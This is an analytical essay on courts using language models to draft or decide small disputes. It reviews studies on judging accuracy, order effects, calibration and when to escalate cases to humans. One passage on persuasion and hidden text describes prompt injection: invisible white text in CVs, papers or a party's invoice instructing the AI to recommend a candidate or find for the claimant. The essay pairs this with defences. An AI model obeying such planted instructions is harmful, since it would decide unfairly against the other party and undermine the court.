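Sir Geoffrey Vos doubts that judges will keep checking AI advice, because AI can produce it much faster than they can verify it. In the Sydney lecture reported by Legal Futures, he predicted that a judge with 1,000 AI recommendations to check would "inevitably" end up approving them, because checking costs too much and takes too long.

In the Los Angeles study, research assistants took 14.1 minutes to label each case, so 1,000 cases would take them 235 hours, or nearly six working weeks. At the court's four minutes each, 1,000 cases would take 67 hours. The court approved all 92 requests in the sample without any machine recommendation, so time pressure alone can produce this result. A recommendation would make approval even easier, because it would give the reviewer a reason to cite.

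"Inevitably" is too strong, though, because courts can decide how much review time to pay for. Reviewing all 30,000 requests at 14.1 minutes each would take about 7,050 hours a year, compared with 2,000 at present. If a full-time employee works 1,700 hours a year, the court would need about three more employees. The largest trial court in the United States can afford that, at least for simple debt cases. Contested cases take much longer to check, so Vos's prediction is more convincing there.

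### Ways to improve review

Making reviewers decide before they see the draft improves their first answer, but the experiment with the suspects suggests that they shouldn't be free to change it afterwards. Of the participants who judged first, 66% were right about the suspect the AI had rated wrongly, but only 43% corrected the rating in the end. A third person checking every disagreement would have seen at least 66% of the wrong ratings, along with many correct ones, since participants often misjudged the other suspects. A reviewer who decides every case from the file saves no time, so deciding first makes more sense for a sample or for difficult cases.

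Some judges already decide a case before having AI draft the ruling. Judge Rodriguez of the federal court in western Texas told Minnesota Lawyer (2026) that he sometimes does this in areas he knows well. He also co-wrote a survey in which more than 60% of 112 federal judges said they had used an AI tool at least once in their work. Deciding first keeps the AI's draft from anchoring his judgment, but he loses the chance to test that judgment by writing the reasons himself, which the Quebec court considered part of deciding.

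A cap on caseload is easier to enforce, although it can only guarantee that reviewers have time to read the file, not that they read it. At 14.1 minutes per case, a reviewer can check 34 default judgments in an eight-hour day, while a reviewer who spends four minutes on each can check 120. No study here compared time limits directly, and the students had a checklist as well as more time, so it is unclear how much the extra minutes contributed.

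Courts could also record how often reviewers change a draft. Agudo and colleagues report that officials in Catalonia disagreed with a risk assessment program called RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, though only 18% of the prisoners it rated as high-risk went on to reoffend. A high-risk label can be reasonable even if most such prisoners never reoffend, but such close agreement with an imprecise tool suggests that officials weren't adding much judgment. The rate is a poor target, because reviewers who know that managers are watching it can change a few words in every draft.

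Planted test errors make the override rate much more informative. If the court mixes drafts with known mistakes into the normal work, it learns what share of them reviewers catch (c). It can then estimate how many real mistakes got through:

missed mistakes = mistakes found × (1 − c) ÷ c.

If reviewers correct 22 real mistakes in 1,000 drafts and catch 44% of the planted ones, they have probably missed about 28 real mistakes. This estimate assumes that the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as the real ones, and nobody can plant a kind of mistake they haven't thought of. It also requires a fair number of planted mistakes, because with only 50, a measured rate of 44% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 58%. Planting mistakes regularly might also keep reviewers more alert, because they would see mistakes more often.

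The court must make sure that no planted draft reaches the parties. The Washington Times (2025) reported that two federal judges had withdrawn faulty opinions that their offices had posted before the usual checks, one of them based on a law student's research with ChatGPT. Software could prevent such releases by blocking planted drafts and holding every other draft until a named reviewer has answered each item on the checklist.

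## Language models that decide disputes, and when to pass a case to a person

Having a person check every draft is expensive, so a court that uses a language model will want to send people only the cases the model is likely to get wrong. For this to work, the model has to be right most of the time, and it has to be less confident when it is wrong. In recent experiments, the best models applied a stated legal rule without a mistake. But when they had to work out what had happened in an online sale, they did hardly better than a policy of always siding with the seller. Models also tend to overstate their confidence, and a court can correct for this only if it has cases with known answers to test them on.

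### A car accident and a damages cap

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 an invented case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A driver crashes and badly injures the friend beside him. Her damages for pain, scars and lost enjoyment of life come to $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law doesn't. The friends live in one of these states and the accident happens in the other, so the judge has to choose which state's law applies.

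The experiment used eight versions of the case, which varied where the court sat, where the accident happened and which friend deserved more sympathy. In half of them the court sits in Wyoming, where a fixed rule selects the law of the place of the accident. In the other half it sits in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, assumed in the experiment to be the friends' home state.

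GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and followed the law in all 200 runs. The judges, who had 50 minutes each, followed it 52% of the time. None of the models in this table is from late 2026.

| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4.1 | 50% |

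GPT-4.1 applied the law of the friends' home state every time, so it was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run. Its errors were completely correlated, even though its overall score was about what coin-tossing would produce. A court that had tested it only on South Dakota cases would have seen a perfect score.

GPT-5's result is narrower than it sounds, because the 200 runs are one model's answers to eight versions of one question, and the model had the relevant law and both sides' arguments. Models from 2025 did much worse on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, getting 72% of the facts right on average but less than 40% of the legal reasoning (*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, 2025). The judges who marked one answer said "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

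### A war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran's earlier study, *Judge AI*, compared GPT-4o with 31 federal judges and 91 law students. They all decided an appeal by a military commander whom a lower court had convicted of aiding war crimes. Precedent supported the conviction in some versions of the case and opposed it in others, and the commander was either remorseful or openly contemptuous of the court.

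When the precedent supported the conviction and the commander was remorseful, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while about 40% of the judges did. Telling the model that real judges are influenced by sympathy didn't make it more lenient towards the commander. Three of the 31 judges wrote reasons that contradicted their decision. The model never did this, but the judges were working under time pressure.

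The commander's character affected several other models that could read the whole file, and one of them was harsher when the commander was remorseful. A court therefore can't assume that irrelevant facts won't affect one model just because they didn't affect another.

*Judge AI* concludes that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals, because it decided like the students and few people would prefer students as judges. This argument is weaker for small claims. Experience may teach a judge when a rule would cause an injustice, but counting 30 days doesn't require that skill, and the law students in Los Angeles caught defects that the court had missed. *Judge AI* also suggests that AI could decide low-stakes disputes by applying rules mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results. But applying the rules is the easier part of a small claim, and somebody still has to find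 out what happened.

### Disputed online purchases

*CyberJurors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a small claim. It tests how often language models reach the same result as a jury in 6,000 real disputes between buyers and sellers on an online shopping platform. The platform shows the chat history, photos and videos to 17 volunteer jurors, and the majority decides.

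| Method | Agreement with the jury |
|---|---|
| Weakest single model (Llama 3.2 90B Vision) | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59% |
| Always choosing the seller | 63% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3 Pro) | 64% |
| CyberJurors, a system of 17 simulated jurors | 73% |

A case contains 14 images on average, and the decisive clue may be a blinking light in a video. Models given the images did slightly worse on average than models given only text, apparently because they missed the relevant detail among so much evidence. CyberJurors has each simulated juror identify the point in dispute, select the relevant evidence and compare the two sides' cases. The jurors also receive guidelines drawn from past verdicts and discuss the case for up to three rounds.

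The underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, agreed with the jury only 53% of the time when used alone. The gain of 20 points came from organising the work better, so the same method would probably do better with a model from late 2026. Going from one structured juror to 17 added about five points but took about 17 times as much computation.

The system was right more than 80% of the time in easy cases, where the human jurors had largely agreed. In one group of cases where the human jurors had split 11 to 6, the simulated jurors matched the majority only 37% of the time when they voted independently. Discussion raised this by nine percentage points, to about 46%.

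### What "correct" means when judges disagree

Posner and Saran compare models' decisions with the law as the experiment's designers read it, while Sun and colleagues compare them with a majority vote. The two standards would nearly always match in a case about a missed deadline, but they may not in one about the value of a badly mended table leg.

Posner and Saran doubt that the judges' 52% measures error. South Dakota's standard lets a judge consider where the injury happened and where the parties' relationship was centred, among other things. One judge chose Kansas law because the friends had rented the car there and the victim had been treated there, which looks like a defensible use of discretion.

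The fixed rule in Wyoming leaves no such room, but some judges still didn't follow it. Across all versions, judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, though the law called for it in 46%. Posner and Saran suspect that many thought it unjust to withhold half a million dollars from a badly injured woman. Whether a model that always applies the cap when the law calls for it is a better judge depends on whether people want judges to make such exceptions. The question comes up less often in a dispute over a 600-euro invoice, but a judge may still hesitate to enforce a harsh late fee.

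Experts also disagree when none of them appeals to justice. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reproduces a Thai bar exam answer that one examiner gave 1 point and another gave 7. The first penalised the candidate for omitting the decisive section of the law, and the second thought the answer implied it. Three models gave it 5.5 or 6. This is one selected example, but no score could have agreed with both examiners.

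The rulings used to test a model are sometimes doubtful themselves. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) tested whether models could reproduce the final rulings on 259 disputed bets on Polymarket, a prediction market that settles such disputes by vote. Those votes may be biased or open to manipulation, which is one reason to consider using AI there, but it also makes them an odd standard for judging the AI.

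Where the law allows two answers, a model may give the same one every time. GPT-5 chose the home state in all 100 of its South Dakota runs. This treats like cases alike, which is an advantage over judges who split. But it also makes one contestable reading the rule for everybody, although no legislature or appeal court has chosen it. A court testing a model should have several judges decide each case, and count the model's answer as a clear error only if none of them would defend it.

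### Repeated runs and the order of the arguments

A decision shouldn't depend on which party's argument the model reads first. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested whether it does, using 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose cases that had split the human judges, so competent lawyers could defend either result. They tested 20 model set-ups, mostly with models from 2025.

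When the researchers swapped the order of the two parties and their arguments, 11% to 58% of the results changed, depending on the model, and 11% to 18% changed for the large commercial models. Some of this is ordinary variation between runs. Without any arguments, the models gave their most common answer to a case 71% to 97% of the time. But for nearly all the models, swapping the order changed more results than that variation would explain.

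Older models were less stable. Posner and Saran cite a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which some models from 2024 gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. They also cite work by Choi showing that small changes in wording can alter a model's legal answers. GPT-5 stayed at 100% when Posner and Saran reworded its instructions. Wording seems to have little effect when a rule is clear, but almost anything can change the result in a close case.

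A court can use this instability as a warning by running every case twice, with the order of the parties reversed the second time. If the results differ, a person should decide. The check costs little, but it misses any mistake the model makes consistently, as GPT-4.1 did in Wyoming.

Asking a second model is also less of a safeguard than it seems. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which an automated grader was confidently wrong, and in 73 of them the middle score of three other language models was the same wrong answer. The task was marking texts against set criteria, so the figure may not apply to legal disputes. It is still a reason not to count three agreeing models as three independent opinions.

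### Persuasion, hidden text and false photos

Suttle and Lillis also had four models of different ability write the arguments, and assigned the models to the two sides at random. If the advocate's ability made no difference, each model would win half of its cases. The most persuasive model beat the least persuasive in between 63% and more than 90% of their cases, depending on which model judged. With the large commercial models as judges, it won between 66% and 79%.

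Good lawyers presumably sway human judges too, but the study measured this effect only in models. It also used hard cases, and the quality of an argument should matter less in easy ones, such as when an invoice is clearly unpaid. Still, debt collectors are more likely than debtors to pay for the best drafting software, so a judge swayed by well-written arguments would favour the side that files thousands of claims.

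A model that resists persuasion isn't necessarily better at deciding disputes. The least persuadable set-up in the study, a small version of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, also changed 58% of its results when the parties swapped places. It apparently resisted the better argument because it failed to distinguish it from the weaker one.

A party can also try to give the model instructions. White text on a white page is invisible to a person, but software that extracts the text will pass it to the model. *PhantomLint* (2025) found many real CVs with hidden instructions, almost all of which told the AI to recommend the candidate. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that such instructions can control AI-written reviews of research papers almost completely, though the instructions failed in the paper's own tests when the user had explicitly asked for criticism.

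The joiner could hide a line in his invoice telling the model to find for the claimant. A court could defend against this by turning each document into an image and giving the model only the text visible to a person. It should also keep the parties' documents separate from its instructions to the model.

Neither step helps against false evidence. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) describes buyers who use AI to support false refund claims. If a customer submits a generated photo of a broken table leg, the model may reach the wrong result even if its reasoning is sound. The joiner is the person most likely to notice that the leg in the photo isn't his, so he has to see the photo before the decision.

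### When the machine should decide alone

If a well-calibrated model reports 90% confidence in 1,000 decisions, about 900 of them are correct. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful for sorting cases. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which cases need a person.

Suppose an uncorrected error costs 600 euros, a human review costs 30 euros, and the reviewer is always right. If the machine's confidence is 90%, letting it decide alone costs 10% × 600 = 60 euros on average, so the review is worth it. At 98%, the average cost is 12 euros, so the review would waste money. The two options cost the same at 95%, so the machine should decide alone only above that.

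Reviewers make mistakes too. If they err in 2% of cases, a review costs 30 + 2% × 600 = 42 euros. The machine should then decide alone when its chance of error is below 42 ÷ 600 = 7%, so the threshold falls to 93%. In general,

threshold = 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of a standing error) − reviewer's error rate.

A 2% error rate assumes that the reviewer decides the case rather than only reading the machine's draft. A reviewer who only reads the draft and catches 44% of its mistakes, as the teaching experts did, saves an average of 264 euros per wrong draft. A 30-euro review then pays for itself only if more than about 11% of drafts are wrong (30 ÷ 264), which lowers the threshold to about 89%. Under the formula, fewer cases go to bad reviewers, although a court might do better to improve the reviewing.

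The 600 euro figure is a judgement about how bad a wrong decision is. An economist might put the loss lower because the other party has the money, but a tenant who can't pay the rent because of the order would put it much higher.

### What overconfidence costs

The formula assumes that 96% confidence means being right 96% of the time. Suppose the machine reports 96% confidence in 10,000 cases. The court expects each decision to cost 24 euros in mistakes, which is 18 euros less than a review, so it lets the machine decide all of them to save 180,000 euros. If only 90% of the decisions are right, each costs 60 euros, and the court loses 180,000 euros compared with reviewing every case. The machine makes 1,000 wrong decisions, when the court expected 400 and reviewers would have left 200.

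*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) measured how well models' confidence matched their accuracy, using models that are now long out of date. GPT-4-turbo was asked which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. It was right 72% of the time, but its confidence and accuracy differed by about 22 percentage points on average, mostly because it was too confident. When asked to state its confidence as a number, it gave a correct judgment a higher number than an incorrect one only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

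### How "Trust or Escalate" sets a threshold

Jung and colleagues' method doesn't take the model's confidence at face value. It chooses the threshold from cases that people have already judged, in five steps:

1. The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with the majority of human judges, and accepts a 10% risk that the method will miss it.
2. People judge a set of examples, usually 500 in this study.
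3. The model judges each example five times. Each time it first sees five examples of how people judged other cases, where possible all from the same person, so that it imitates five different people. The average probability it gives to the winning answer is its confidence, which is low if the imitated people disagree.
4. The program starts with a very strict threshold, such as 99.9%, and lowers it gradually. At each level it counts the model's mistakes among the examples above the threshold and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. It keeps the lowest threshold it reaches before that figure exceeds the 10% that the target allows.
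5. For new cases, a cheap model goes first and decides those above its threshold. It passes the rest to a stronger model with its own threshold, and the cases that no model is confident about remain undecided, so a court would give them to a person.

The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

P(model agrees with people | confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α.

α is the share of disagreement the user will tolerate, and δ is the risk of missing the target. Both are 10% in this example.

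The fourth step requires a safety margin. Suppose a court tolerates a 5% error rate and 300 of its test cases lie above some threshold. The threshold passes if the model made 9 mistakes on those cases (3%) but fails if it made 10, because a system with a true error rate of 5% would make 10 or fewer about 11% of the time, which is more than the accepted risk of 10%.

The researchers tested the method 1,000 times on summaries of online posts, each time with a different random choice of examples. The target was 90% agreement.

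| Method | Cases the models decided | Tests that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo decides when its confidence is at least 90% | 90% | 42% |
| "Trust or Escalate" | 56% | 91% |

Reliably reaching 90% agreement meant leaving 44% of the cases undecided. Comparisons of chatbot answers showed the same trade-off: the models could decide about 79% of cases at a target of 80% agreement, but only 63% at a target of 85%. A better model would decide more cases at any given target. Low confidence was also a sign that a case was hard, since people agreed with each other less on the examples the models left undecided (82%) than on the others (90%).

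The method guarantees agreement with the people who judged the examples, even if they were wrong. If a court used its past default judgments as examples and had overlooked the same defects in all of them, the model could satisfy the guarantee by overlooking those defects too.

### When the kind of claim changes

The guarantee is also an average over all cases above the threshold, and it holds only if new cases resemble the examples. Jung and colleagues tested a mild change by setting the thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The method still met its target more than 90% of the time. A court could face a much bigger change if, say, a new app made it easy to sue over defective work.

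Suppose the machine is right in 97% of the cases above the threshold that concern unpaid invoices, but in only 77% of those that concern defective work. Defect cases make up 10% of these cases at first, so the machine is right 95% of the time overall. Then their share rises to 50%, and the machine's accuracy falls to 87%. The table shows the average cost per case, assuming the same costs as before and a reviewer who errs in 2% of cases.

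| Share of defect cases | Machine decides all of them | Person decides defect cases | Person decides everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €30 | €20.40 | €42 |
| 50% | €78 | €30 | €42 |

The machine's reported confidence may not change while this happens. The court would notice only if it kept having people decide a random sample of the confident cases, sorted by type of claim. The first row also shows that the machine should never have decided the defect cases, although its good average hid how poorly it did on them.

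### Thresholds by subject, amount and missing evidence

A rule that sends every dispute over defective work to a person would have protected the court in this example, even if nobody had measured the machine's confidence. The parties can predict how the rule will apply, and a persuasive or overconfident text doesn't affect it. But it also sends easy cases to people and depends on an honest description of the claim, as does Germany's similar rule excluding high-interest credit from payment orders.

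An amount is easier to check. The formula already implies a different confidence threshold for each amount. In this table, the assumed cost of a wrong decision is exactly the sum in dispute.

| Sum in dispute | Machine decides alone above |
|---|---|
| €100 | 68% |
| €600 | 93% |
| €3,000 | 97% |

Few people would accept a court that let a machine decide 100-euro claims with a one in three chance of being wrong, even if each review cost more than it saved. A court would need to set a minimum accuracy for all claims, regardless of the formula's result. A fixed limit on the amount also encourages people to file claims just below it, and a claim for 90 euros can be harder to decide than one for 3,000.

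Chinese shopping platforms combine several rules for handling refund requests, according to interviews in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*. They consider the value of the order (one worker mentioned a limit of 20 yuan), the evidence and the customer's status. Requests for a refund without a return must go to a person, and unusually frequent refunds also trigger a manual review. This last rule depends on a pattern across cases, which a model's confidence in a single claim can't reveal.

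A system can also escalate a case because evidence is missing. In *Reviewing the Reviewer*, Du, Li and Huang (2026) built such a system for appeals by online sellers whom a platform had blocked. A first reviewer had rejected each appeal, and a second had re-examined it. A language model alone agreed with the second reviewer in 71% of cases. It often failed because the second reviewer had checked something that wasn't in the file, such as whether a supplier existed.

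The new system learns from past cases which checks that kind of decision requires. If the file contains no evidence for an essential check, the system requests the missing document, even if the model could have written a plausible answer without it. This option alone raised agreement to 87.5%, and a structured library of past corrections raised it to 95.8%, though the test set seems to have had only about 25 cases.

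In live use, the system's decision matched the second reviewer's in 132 of 136 cases. In three of the other four, it requested more information when the reviewer rejected the appeal, which caused some delay. In the fourth, it would have continued to block a seller whom the reviewer reinstated.
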